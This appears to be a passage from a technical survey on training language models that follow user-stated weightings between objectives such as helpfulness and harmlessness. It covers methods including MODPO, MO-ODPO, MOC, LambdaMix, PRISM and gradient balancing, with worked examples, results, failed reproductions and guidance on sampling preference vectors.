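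Directional preference alignment represents a user's preferences as a direction instead of target scores, which avoids unreachable targets such as "helpfulness 10, verbosity 1" for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew five directions for each prompt, generated 16 answers for each direction, and kept the answer that scored highest in that direction. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the chosen answers, with the direction in the prompt, and used the new model to generate answers for the next round.

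Choosing the best answer gives the model a better example to imitate in each round. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Over four rounds, each model's trade-offs between helpfulness and brevity dominated those of the previous round's model, SteerLM and an ordinary DPO model. The reward model used to choose the training answers also produced the scores for this comparison. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the method still beat SteerLM but was about level with DPO.

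### Adding objectives to DPO

Imitation trains the model on one answer at a time, whereas DPO trains it on a comparison between two. Comparing answers is difficult when there are several objectives, because people may prefer one answer for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, handle this with MODPO (multi-objective DPO). They take human comparisons on one objective, $k$, and use reward models for the others. For a fixed $w$, the formula for the ideal policy gives

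$$w \cdot r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Solving this for $r_k$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model cancels $Z$, as in ordinary DPO. Let $y^+$ be the answer that people preferred on objective $k$ and $y^-$ the other one. Let $\Delta$ be the log of how much more training has raised the probability of $y^+$ than that of $y^-$:

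$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The loss is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\Delta \;-\; \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{m \neq k} w_m\big(r_m(x,y^+) - r_m(x,y^-)\big)\right)$$

The last term is called the margin. Suppose 73% of people find one answer more helpful than another, which corresponds to a lead of one point, but it scores two points lower on harmlessness. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.5$, the expression inside the sigmoid is $\Delta + 2$. The loss is lowest when the sigmoid equals 0.73, which means $\Delta + 2 = 1$ and $\Delta = -1$. The model therefore learns to favour the less helpful answer, because its two-point lead in harmlessness outweighs its one-point deficit in helpfulness. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0.8$,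 and the model favours the more helpful answer.

On 10,000 BeaverTails examples, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of specialists trained with reinforcement learning. MODPO did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is an easy strategy to discover. Training one model took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. But $w$ is fixed during each MODPO run, so the six weight settings that Zhou and colleagues tested needed six models, or about 24 GPU-hours. The loss doesn't require a fixed $w$, as long as $w_k$ is above zero, so developers could in principle draw a new $w$ for each pair and write it into the prompt.

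Two methods do train a single model with DPO. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) puts a requested level for each objective in the prompt, such as "Helpfulness: 5". It first trains by imitation, much like SteerLM, and then uses a version of DPO conditioned on the same levels. Gupta and colleagues point out that this requires scores on every objective for every training answer, while human comparisons for different objectives usually come in separate datasets. Manyika's thesis, *Steerable Alignment with Conditional Multiobjective Preference Optimization* (2024), also conditions a DPO model on attributes such as helpfulness and humour. In the thesis's own tests, this model's answers were preferred to those of SteerLM and of separate DPO models for each attribute.

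### Multi-Objective Online DPO

MO-ODPO avoids the need for fully labelled data by having the model generate its own pairs during training. Separate reward models, which can come from separate datasets, then score them. For each prompt $x$, training goes through six steps:

1. Draw a preference vector $w$ at random and round it to one decimal place.
2. Put the weights before the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2", inside markers for a system instruction.
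3. Generate two answers with the current model, both under this prefix.
4. Score each answer on every objective. The reward models see the original prompt without the prefix.
5. Add up each answer's scores using the weights in $w$, and label the answer with the higher total $y^+$ and the other $y^-$.
6. Update the model with the ordinary DPO loss, given the prefix:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, w)}\right)$$

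Gupta and colleagues rescale every reward to between roughly 0 and 1 before step 5. They found that giving the reference model the prefix made no difference.

The preference affects the loss through both the prefix and the label. If the label is the same for every $w$, the pair doesn't teach the model to use the prefix. The table shows the weighted rewards for two pairs of answers, with helpfulness scores listed before harmlessness scores.

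| Answer | Scores | $w=(0.2, 0.8)$ | $w=(0.5, 0.5)$ | $w=(0.8, 0.2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Better of A and B | | B | B | A |
| C | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Better of C and D | | C | C | C |

A scores 0.4 higher than B on helpfulness and 0.6 lower on harmlessness, so the preference label switches from B to A when the weight on helpfulness passes $0.6/(0.4+0.6) = 0.6$. From many such pairs, the model can learn to give answers like A when the weight on helpfulness is high.

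C is better than D on both objectives, so no $w$ can flip the label. Training on this pair still teaches the model to give better answers, but it teaches nothing about the preference. Some methods look for such pairs on purpose, including SIPO, which Lee and colleagues describe as training on answers that dominate the originals. C's lead grows from 0.12 to 0.18 as the weight moves to helpfulness. MODPO's margin would use this difference, but MO-ODPO's label discards it.

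This may explain why MO-ODPO's scores rose before its range widened. If the weight on helpfulness is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, B is labeled better about 60% of the time and A about 40%. Until the model learns to use the prefix, the updates from A and B mostly cancel out, while those from C and D all push the model in the same direction.

### Results on PaLM 2

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on HH-RLHF, for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, for summary quality and factual consistency. They gave each method roughly the same compute. At both sizes and on both datasets, MO-ODPO's trade-offs dominated those of Rewards-in-Context, merged specialist models trained with reinforcement learning, and a single prompted model trained with reinforcement learning. The trade-offs MO-ODPO produced at different settings were also evenly spread.

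MO-ODPO did not dominate merged specialists trained with online DPO. The merged specialists covered a very wide range and scored highest on each single objective, since each specialist trained on only one. MO-ODPO offered better trade-offs between these extremes.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra served as a judge that didn't rely on the training rewards. It compared 1,000 answers from MO-ODPO with each rival's, with the two objectives weighted 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse. A method won only if its answer was better on one objective and at least as good on the other, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same whichever answer came first. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than its rivals'. The lead was smallest over the prompted model trained with reinforcement learning. Because that model also received its weights in the prompt, this comparison is the fairest test of the DPO loss itself, and the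 benefit of that loss seems modest.

An example from Gupta and colleagues also shows how hard it is to judge control from single answers. A user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the model trained with reinforcement learning suggested writing a fake CV, while the one trained with MO-ODPO advised against the plan and listed the risks. Gupta and colleagues see the second answer as a good balance. It is safer, but it gives little of the help the user asked for, despite the 80% weight on helpfulness.

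### The failed reproduction on Llama 2

MO-ODPO collapsed when Lee and colleagues reimplemented it on Llama 2 7B and trained it with adapters on BeaverTails. They had no runnable code from the original work. They tried three learning rates, three distributions for drawing $w$ and two values of $\beta$, and rescaled the rewards as Gupta and colleagues had. The collapse affected both pairs of objectives, harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness, and up to four passes over the data raised the scores only slightly.

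Lee and colleagues' explanation for the collapse is that the DPO loss uses only which of two answers has the higher weighted reward. If the starting model's answers don't already differ along both objectives, changing the weighting $w$ never changes the label, and the model cannot learn to follow it. The original work used a larger model, trained all of its parameters and trained for longer. They therefore conclude that the result depends mainly on how steerable the starting model is, and describe the collapse as a property of their setting, not of MO-ODPO.

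Some of the evidence fits this. Gupta and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to follow directions in a prompt, while Llama 2 barely reacted to stated weights before training. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because MO-ODPO also worked on the smaller PaLM 2 model.

Other results from Lee and colleagues suggest that the starting model does not fully explain why MO-ODPO didn't learn to follow the weights. When they checked BeaverTails for conflict, the harmlessness and helpfulness scores ranked only 26% of answer pairs in the same order. If that also holds for two answers to the same prompt, the label depends on $w$ for about 74% of MO-ODPO's pairs. MAESTRO, which uses reinforcement learning, did learn to follow the weights from the same starting model with the same size of adapter.

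The size of the score differences may matter more than how often labels can flip. A pair that differs by 0.02 on helpfulness and −0.01 on harmlessness gets a label as definite as the one for A and B. If a model usually gives two similar answers to a prompt, many labels will reflect errors in the reward models. Reinforcement learning on the weighted reward gives such small differences less influence. But MAESTRO also describes the objectives in its prompt and chooses its training preferences differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite ranking on PaLM 2, where online DPO gave better control than reinforcement learning with the same prompt format.

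Before using MO-ODPO, developers can extend the earlier check for conflict by counting the pairs of answers to the same prompt whose label changes between $w=(0.2, 0.8)$ and $w=(0.8, 0.2)$. They should also check that a second reward model for each objective agrees on which answer is better. If few labels change, or the reward models often disagree, the model will learn little about following preferences from the comparisons.

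## Training with reinforcement learning

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning uses the size of the differences between answers' scores, and it can compare more than two answers at once.

### One training step

With GRPO, one training step for a preference-conditioned policy goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt $x$ and a preference vector $w$. The draw can be random or, as in MAESTRO, favour the preferences that the model currently serves worst.
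2. Generate a group of responses from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w)$.
3. Score every response on every objective.
4. Combine the scores using $w$, and work out each response's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected.
5. Make responses with positive advantages more likely, and those with negative advantages less likely, for this $x$ and $w$. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves.

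PPO differs mainly in step 4, where its extra network, the critic, also needs $w$ as an input.

Suppose the program draws $w = (0.7, 0.3)$ for helpfulness and harmlessness and generates four responses. The last column shows what would happen if step 4 used (0.3, 0.7) instead.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted reward | Advantage | Advantage with (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
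| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.88 | −1.46 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | −0.44 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | −1.20 | 0.18 |

### Why generation and update need the same preference

If step 4 used (0.3, 0.7), the model would learn to avoid its most helpful response when a user puts 70% of the weight on helpfulness. If step 4 drew its weights independently of those in the prompt, training would push the model's responses towards the same average balance for every stated preference, and would not reward the model for reacting to $w$. LambdaMix lost range this way in the earlier ablation.

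*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version of PPO that meets this requirement. The policy and the critic both receive $w$, and the loss combines the objectives' advantages using the same $w$. The baseline without control is a policy that does not receive $w$ and so learns one compromise for all preferences.

In GRPO, all responses in a group also need the same weights $w$. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) explains that the group's average replaces the critic, so every response in the group must be scored under one set of weights. If harmlessness scores average 8 and helpfulness scores average 5, a good response for a user who prioritizes helpfulness could score below a mediocre one for a user who prioritizes harmlessness.

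Responses generated under one preference $w$ are hard to reuse for training under another. Once a response has its scores, its weighted reward under any other $w$ is easy to compute, but the policy generated the response under the old $w$. Correcting for this means multiplying by the ratio of the response's probabilities under the new and old preferences, and this ratio quickly becomes extreme. If each token is 1% more likely under the new preference, a 128-token response is 3.6 times as likely.

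Relabelling can also narrow the range of preferences covered in training. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies robots whose training episodes are relabelled with the trade-off the robot actually achieved. A simulated hopping robot that fell within a few dozen steps achieved much the same trade-off whatever trade-off was requested, so the relabelled data covered only a small cluster of preferences.

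### Combining rewards before or after estimating advantages

If an advantage is just a score minus its average, weighting the scores before or after subtracting the averages gives the same result. Response 1 is 2 points above average on helpfulness and 2 below on harmlessness, so weighting these differences gives $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$. Its weighted reward, 2.8, is also 0.8 above the average of 2.0.

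The order matters once training divides by the spread of the scores. The table above weights first and divides afterwards. With each objective standardised first, response 1 gets 0.34 and response 2 gets 0.38, so their order switches. Rownak and colleagues prove that standardising first amounts to training on different weights:

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i/s_i}{\sum_j w_j/s_j}$$

where $s_i$ is the spread of objective $i$'s scores within the group. Here the spreads are 1.83 and 1.41, so a stated 70/30 becomes about 64/36. The distortion changes as the policy changes. It disappears only if the spreads are equal or all the weight is on one objective.

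Rownak and colleagues therefore recommend weighting before standardising. They study a hybrid powertrain for heavy vehicles, where fixed constants had already put six cost terms on a common scale. With learned reward models, the raw weights mean little, so the earlier case for standardising first still holds.

*BalCapRL* (2026) objects, conversely, that weighting first discards information, because responses with the same weighted reward get the same advantage whatever their mix of scores. For a conditioned model, giving them the same advantage seems correct, because a user whose preferences really are a weighted sum has no reason to prefer one of those responses over another.

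Conflicting objectives cause a more serious problem. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum hardly varies, so GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation and amplifies noise. In a conditioned model, this affects balanced preferences most. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.95, the weighted reward has a standard deviation of 1 at $w = (1, 0)$ but only 0.16 at $(0.5, 0.5)$. GDPO avoids this division within each group, but it then standardises again over the batch, which can bring the problem back if the whole batch shares one balanced $w$.

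### Multi-Objective Control

MOC (Multi-Objective Control), the method of He and colleagues, adds a second goal to the weighted reward. It requires the model's average scores to match the preference vector numerically:

$$\max_\theta \big(J_1, \dots, J_N\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)],\, w\big) \le \phi \;\text{ for every training } w$$

$J_m$ is the PPO goal for objective $m$, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the average scores and the weights. He and colleagues set the tolerance $\phi$ to 0.1 and train on eleven preference vectors. Solving for several goals under eleven constraints is too hard at this scale, so they relax the problem to two terms:

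$$\max_\theta \; c_1\, w \cdot J \;-\; c_2 \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[r],\, w) - \phi\big)$$

The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ are non-negative and sum to 1. MOC recalculates them at every step, because the two terms may pull the parameters in different directions. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the weighted reward, meaning the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest, and $g_2$ the same for the matching term. MOC looks for the shortest possible mixture of the two:

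$$\min_{c_1 + c_2 = 1,\; c_1, c_2 \ge 0} \; \lVert c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2 \rVert^2$$

Unless this mixture has length zero, a small step along it improves both terms. When neither coefficient needs to be cut off at 0 or 1, the solution is

$$c_1 = \frac{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the model has two parameters, with $g_1 = (4, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Then $\lVert g_2 \rVert^2 = 2$, $g_1 \cdot g_2 = -3$ and $\lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2 = 25$, so $c_1 = 5/25 = 0.2$ and $c_2 = 0.8$. The mixture is $(0, 1)$. Its dot product with each gradient is 1, so both terms improve at the same rate. With equal coefficients, the mixture would be $(1.5, 1)$. Its dot product with $g_2$ is −0.5, so the term with gradient $g_2$ would get worse.

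For a language model, computing these gradients would take a separate backward pass for each objective and another for the matching term. He and colleagues avoid this by noting that every gradient contains the same expensive factor, the derivative of the policy's probabilities with respect to its parameters. They move this factor outside as a constant and minimise the rest:

$$\Big\lVert c_1 \sum_j w_j A_j \;-\; c_2 \sum_j (r_j - w_j) A_j \Big\rVert^2$$

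Here $A_j$ is the advantage on objective $j$, set to zero where PPO's clipping would block the update. The second sum applies only while the MSE exceeds $\phi$. The training program already has all these values, so it can calculate $c_1$ and $c_2$ for each response and then run one ordinary backward pass. This takes about as much compute as RLHF with a single reward.

The guarantee that both terms improve applies to the exact gradients, not to this substitute. The published proof that the substitute is an upper bound also drops a factor of 1/(the old policy's probability). That factor is at least 1, so the proof's last inequality points the wrong way.

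The rule also behaves oddly when a response meets the constraint. The matching term is then zero, and the shortest mixture puts all the weight on it. The published pseudocode makes no exception for this case, so taken literally, the algorithm makes no update for that response, even if the weighted reward could still rise.

### When a reward exceeds its weight

The matching term pushes the score $r_j$ on objective $j$ toward the weight $w_j$, in proportion to $w_j - r_j$. This means it pushes down any score that is above its weight, although the user would presumably prefer an answer that is better on both objectives.

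How often this happens depends on the scale of the rewards. MOC rescales each one using a running mean and standard deviation:

$$r' = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{2 \times \text{std}} + 1$$

An average response therefore scores 1. A weight of 1 sets the target at this average score, a weight of 0.5 sets it one standard deviation below, and a weight of 0 sets it two below. Because 1 is the highest possible weight, the target is never above average.

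For a user with $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, average scores of (1, 1) give an MSE of 0.25. This is above the tolerance of 0.1, so the matching term pushes both scores down while the weighted reward pushes them up. For $w = (1, 0)$, the same scores give an MSE of 0.5, but the matching term lowers only the score for the objective the user doesn't care about. The matching term therefore pushes the extreme settings apart, which improves control, but it tends to make balanced answers worse.

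Centring the rescaled rewards on 0 instead of 1 would reverse this. A weight of 0.5 would then set a target score one standard deviation above average, which is sensible for a user with balanced preferences. Matching scores to weights may be sound, but its effect depends heavily on the value on which the rewards are centred.

He and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5 7B model with each term alone. The full method had a hypervolume of 10.9 and a Kendall's tau of 0.96. These fell to 6.3 and 0.56 with only the weighted reward, and to 1.9 and 0.02 with only the matching term. The matching term was meant to provide control, but it did not do so by itself. Its very low hypervolume is consistent with it mostly pushing scores down.

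### How well MOC works

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with adapters on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. The table shows hypervolumes for MOC and the methods they compared it with.

| Objectives | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | Specialists | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, helpfulness | 14.176 | 6.692 | 6.769 | 6.100 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 10.220 | 9.257 | 9.047 | 8.905 |

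Hypervolume exaggerates MOC's lead on humour because it multiplies the gains on the two objectives. A single setting with equal gains on both objectives would need to be 3.77 above the reference point on each to match MOC's hypervolume, and 2.59 to match that of Rewards-in-Context. MOC's distance is 46% larger.

MOC's hypervolume is twice that of the specialists, which is also puzzling. A specialist has only one preference to learn, so with the same penalty and enough training it should earn at least as much weighted reward at its own setting as a shared model. Testing specialists at only five settings explains some of the gap, but the training runs probably differed in other ways that matter more than conditioning.

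With three objectives (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour), MOC had a hypervolume of 50.3, compared with 27.6 for Rewards-in-Context. The average Kendall's tau between an objective's weight and its score was 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. MOC's control was weaker than with two objectives, but some decline is natural because an objective's score can also depend on how the remaining weight is split between the other two.

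MOC did much worse when Karouzos and Aletras reimplemented it for their comparison with LambdaMix. These are their hypervolumes for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Base model | MOC | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.353 | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.527 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.707 | 0.697 |

MOC was well behind LambdaMix on all four models, and on two of them it produced worse trade-offs than no training. It did better on maths problems with instructions. With the 27-billion-parameter model, its hypervolume of 0.606 was the highest of the four rival conditioned methods, but far below LambdaMix's 0.890.

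The matching term could explain the falls. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores in this set-up were often around 5 and 8. If the reimplementation compared these scores with weights between 0 and 1 without rescaling, the matching term would have pushed both scores down at every setting. Karouzos and Aletras do not say how they scaled the rewards for MOC.

They also replaced PPO's advantages with GRPO's, which may have broken the min-norm step. PPO gives each token its own advantage, so the two terms are long lists of numbers that rarely cancel. GRPO gives the whole response one advantage per objective, so each term becomes a single number. If the program solves the min-norm problem separately for each response, as MOC's pseudocode does, terms with opposite signs cancel exactly and the model learns nothing from that response. A fair test would need MOC's original critic and reward scaling on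 the newer models.

### LambdaMix's group-relative update

LambdaMix has no matching term and no critic. For each prompt, it generates $G = 8$ responses with the adapters mixed according to $w$. It then computes advantages as GDPO does. If $U^{(j)}$ is the weighted sum of response $j$'s standardised scores, with mean $\mu_{\mathcal B}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathcal B}$ over the batch, the advantage is

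$$A^{(j)} = \frac{U^{(j)} - \mu_{\mathcal B}}{\sigma_{\mathcal B} + 0.0001}$$

The loss applies the advantage $A^{(j)}$ to every token $t$ of response $j$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{j,t} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_{j,t} A^{(j)},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{j,t},\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\, A^{(j)}\big) - 0.2\, \mathrm{KL}_{j,t} \Big]$$

$T$ is the total number of tokens. The ratio $\rho_{j,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model generated it, both given the same $w$. The KL term measures how far the current policy is from the frozen base model.

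Each update uses 64 responses, all generated under the same preference. Because each response is used in only one update, $\rho$ should stay very close to 1 and clipping should have little effect. Clipping matters more in MOC, which uses each response four times.

Both methods set the KL coefficient to 0.2, but this doesn't make their penalties equally strong. LambdaMix's advantages have a standard deviation of about 1 at every preference, even where conflicting rewards nearly cancel. A balanced preference can therefore move the policy further from the base model than training on the weighted reward itself would.

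### PRISM: one branch per reward

PRISM, the method in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trains one branch of the model for each reward instead of adding the rewards together. It then combines the branches when generating text.

Let $\pi_k$ be the ideal policy for reward $k$ alone, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}$. Raising each $\pi_k$ to the power $w_k$ and multiplying the results gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{w \cdot r/\beta}$, which is the ideal policy for $w$ before rescaling. In principle, developers could therefore train each branch without choosing weights and still serve every preference.

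PRISM adds a negative branch $\pi^-$, which learns to produce responses that fail on at least one reward, and divides by it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(y \mid x)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

At each token, the program runs every branch, multiplies each branch's logits (the raw scores that become token probabilities) by the user's weight for that branch, $\alpha_k$, and subtracts $\gamma$ times the negative branch's logits.

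The formula is exact for whole responses but only approximate when applied token by token. A next token with high probability under one branch may lead to continuations with low probability under another, and multiplying next-token probabilities does not account for this.

All the branches share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. During training, the combined policy generates the responses, and each positive branch then trains on its own reward. The negative branch updates only its prefix, so training it to fail does not change the shared parameters. Running the branches in parallel keeps the delay per token close to that of one model, but three rewards require four times as much computation.

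The paper reports that PRISM had the highest overall score on science questions with all three models tested, but its lead varied. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.7 against 45.0 for GDPO, mostly because it followed the required format far more often. With Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 69.3 against 68.7 for the best rival. The reported 8-point lead with Qwen2.5-1.5B seems to include an arithmetic error. One of PRISM's averages is listed as 58.45, but the calculation used for the other rows gives 47.62, which would cut the lead to 2.6 points.

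The evidence for control is thin. On a tool-calling benchmark, the paper tested three settings, each weighting one branch at 0.55 and the other two at 0.25. Each objective scored highest when its own branch had the largest weight. But in tests by Karouzos and Aletras, PRISM hardly responded to the weights. Its helpfulness scores varied by at most 0.13 across the eleven settings, with at least five reversals on every model.

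A low learning rate may be the reason, as with Panacea, since it would barely move the prefixes from their starting values. Branches that stay nearly identical give nearly the same answer under any weights, because the exponents always add up to 1.

### Gradient conflict and what balancing can do

PRISM is designed mainly to reduce gradient conflict. Two objectives conflict when their gradients have a negative dot product, as $(4, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ do, so the step that most improves one makes the other worse. If developers add the gradients, the longer one dominates the update. PRISM separates the prefixes, but its positive branches still update shared parameters, so some conflict remains there.

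Gradient-balancing methods change the weight of each objective at each step. The best known is MGDA (the multiple gradient descent algorithm), which applies the min-norm calculation from MOC to the objectives. MGDA finds a direction that improves every objective if one exists. Otherwise, any small gain on one objective worsens another, and balancing can't help further.

Plain MGDA gives more weight to objectives with short gradients, including those that are nearly solved. Suppose two objectives have gradients at right angles. One is nearly solved, with a loss of 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.1, and the other is unsolved, with a loss of 2 and a gradient of length 1. MGDA gives 99% of the weight to the nearly solved objective, and training stalls.

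*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) divides each gradient by its objective's loss before calculating the coefficients, then applies them to the original gradients. In the example, the divided gradients have lengths of 10 for the nearly solved objective and 0.5 for the unsolved one, which now gets 99.75% of the weight.

They first tried this on a two-parameter problem in which both objectives had the same best point but one was much steeper. Their method reached that point in 265 steps. A version that gives all gradients the same length took 319, equal coefficients took 1,201, and plain MGDA never reached it.

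The gains on language models were small. Gemma 2 2B was trained with a separate DPO loss for each of four objectives, including helpfulness and truthfulness, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the best-rated ones in the dataset. MGDA-Decoupled raised the net win rate (wins minus losses) from 13.8% to 16.1%, and it was the only method with a statistically significant overall gain. On helpfulness, it won 56.5% of comparisons, against 56.3% with equal coefficients. With a smaller Qwen model, the version with equal-length gradients did slightly better on three of the four objectives.

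Dividing by the loss also assumes that every loss can get close to zero. DPO losses often can't, because people disagree. If 73% of people prefer one answer to another, the lowest possible average loss on that pair is 0.58, compared with 0.69 before training. The method would treat such an objective as far from solved no matter how well the model had learned it.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues train one model for everyone, and their method does not carry over directly to a model conditioned on user preferences. MGDA searches for steps that sacrifice neither helpfulness nor harmlessness, but a user with $w = (1, 0)$ is willing to give up harmlessness for helpfulness, so balancing the two would override that user's preference. MOC avoids this by balancing the weighted reward against the matching term instead. In a conditioned model, an update for one user can also undo an update for another, because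 both change the same parameters. Separate adapters, as in LambdaMix, reduce this conflict without changing what any user asked for.

### Warning signs during training

The average weighted reward is a poor guide to progress because it changes with $w$. If two objectives have average scores of 5 and 8, changing $w$ can move the weighted reward anywhere between 5 and 8, even if the model learns nothing. Plotting each objective separately, at a few fixed preferences and on the same prompts, is a better way to track progress.

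These plots can show a model improving on one reward at the expense of another. Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full reward for length, while its correctness fell. With GDPO, the model later recovered the lost correctness, but with GRPO, correctness started falling again after about 400 steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. A conditioned model with the same problem would give nearly the same answers across a range of weights.

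Averages can also hide the start of a collapse. In the GRPO run with the smaller model, the longest answers grew sharply after step 400 while the average length reward stayed almost perfect. Plotting the worst few percent of scores alongside the mean would show this earlier.

Reward exploitation is visible when the training reward keeps rising but the answers get worse, as judged by human readers or scored by a reward model not used in training. A fast-growing KL divergence is another hint. Exploitation is easiest to find under the extreme preferences, because no other objective counteracts the exploited reward.

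A model can also stop responding to $w$ while all its scores improve, much like the version of LambdaMix trained with equal weights throughout. Developers can catch this early by computing the log-probability of responses the model has already generated under $w = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, which requires no new text and no reward model. If the two values stay nearly equal for most responses during training, $w$ has almost no effect on the model's output.

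## Choosing which preferences to train on

A conditioned model is trained only on the preference vectors that the developer samples. The choice of vectors matters most when the preference is in the prompt, because the model has to learn from examples what "70% helpful" means. A poor choice can make the model collapse, so that it gives only one or two kinds of answer whatever preference the user states.

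### What the average leaves out

Training usually maximizes the average weighted reward over the sampled preferences. Suppose 10% of the draws fall in a region where the objectives are hard to balance. A change that raises the weighted reward by 1 everywhere else and lowers it by 1 in that region still raises the average by 0.8. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that if the hard region has probability $\varepsilon$, a gain of $\Delta$ outside it and an equal loss inside it change the average by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$. Training on the average therefore favours such a change whenever the hard region gets less than half of the draws.

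A model that could serve every preference perfectly would avoid this problem under any sampling distribution.

### The Dirichlet distribution

Most developers draw $w$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_m$ per objective (unrelated to the KL share $\alpha$ in CLP), and its density is

$$p(w) \propto \prod_m w_m^{\alpha_m-1}$$

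When all the parameters are equal, values below 1 favour extreme preferences, 1 makes every preference equally likely, and values above 1 favour balanced weights. With two objectives, the draws split as follows:

| Parameters | One weight above 0.9 | Both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 57% | 9% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 13% |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 30% | 16% |
| (1, 1) | 20% | 20% |
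| (5, 5) | 0.2% | 47% |

Under (5, 5), only about 18 of every 10,000 training prompts have a weight above 0.9. Unequal parameters shift the average preference. The average weight on objective $m$ is $\alpha_m$ divided by the sum of the parameters, and a larger sum keeps the draws closer to that average.

Extreme weightings also become rarer as developers add objectives. With all Dirichlet parameters at 1, the chance that some weight exceeds 0.9 falls from 20% with two objectives to 3% with three and 0.05% with five. Panacea compensates by sampling evenly and adding extra draws in which one objective has all the weight.

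### Two opposite kinds of collapse

Gupta and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter when training PaLM 2 with MO-ODPO. On dialogue, low values produced a model that was either helpful or harmless and could not balance the two, while higher values gave better control. On summaries, high values gave worse control, bunching all the answers around a single trade-off. The best values were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summaries.

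Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal within dialogue when they trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning. Sampling preferences from (5, 5) was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Sampling from (0.5, 0.5) restored much of that range.

Wang and colleagues compared distribution parameters of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 on summaries, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Lower values tended to improve control but make trade-offs slightly worse. They call the 0.3 distribution "more narrow", but its draws cluster near the extremes rather than around balanced weights, so the result agrees with what Gupta and colleagues found on summaries.

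These results fit a pattern in which training needs more extreme preferences when the objectives conflict less. In the earlier agreement check, harmlessness and helpfulness conflicted most, humour and helpfulness less, and the two summary scores least.

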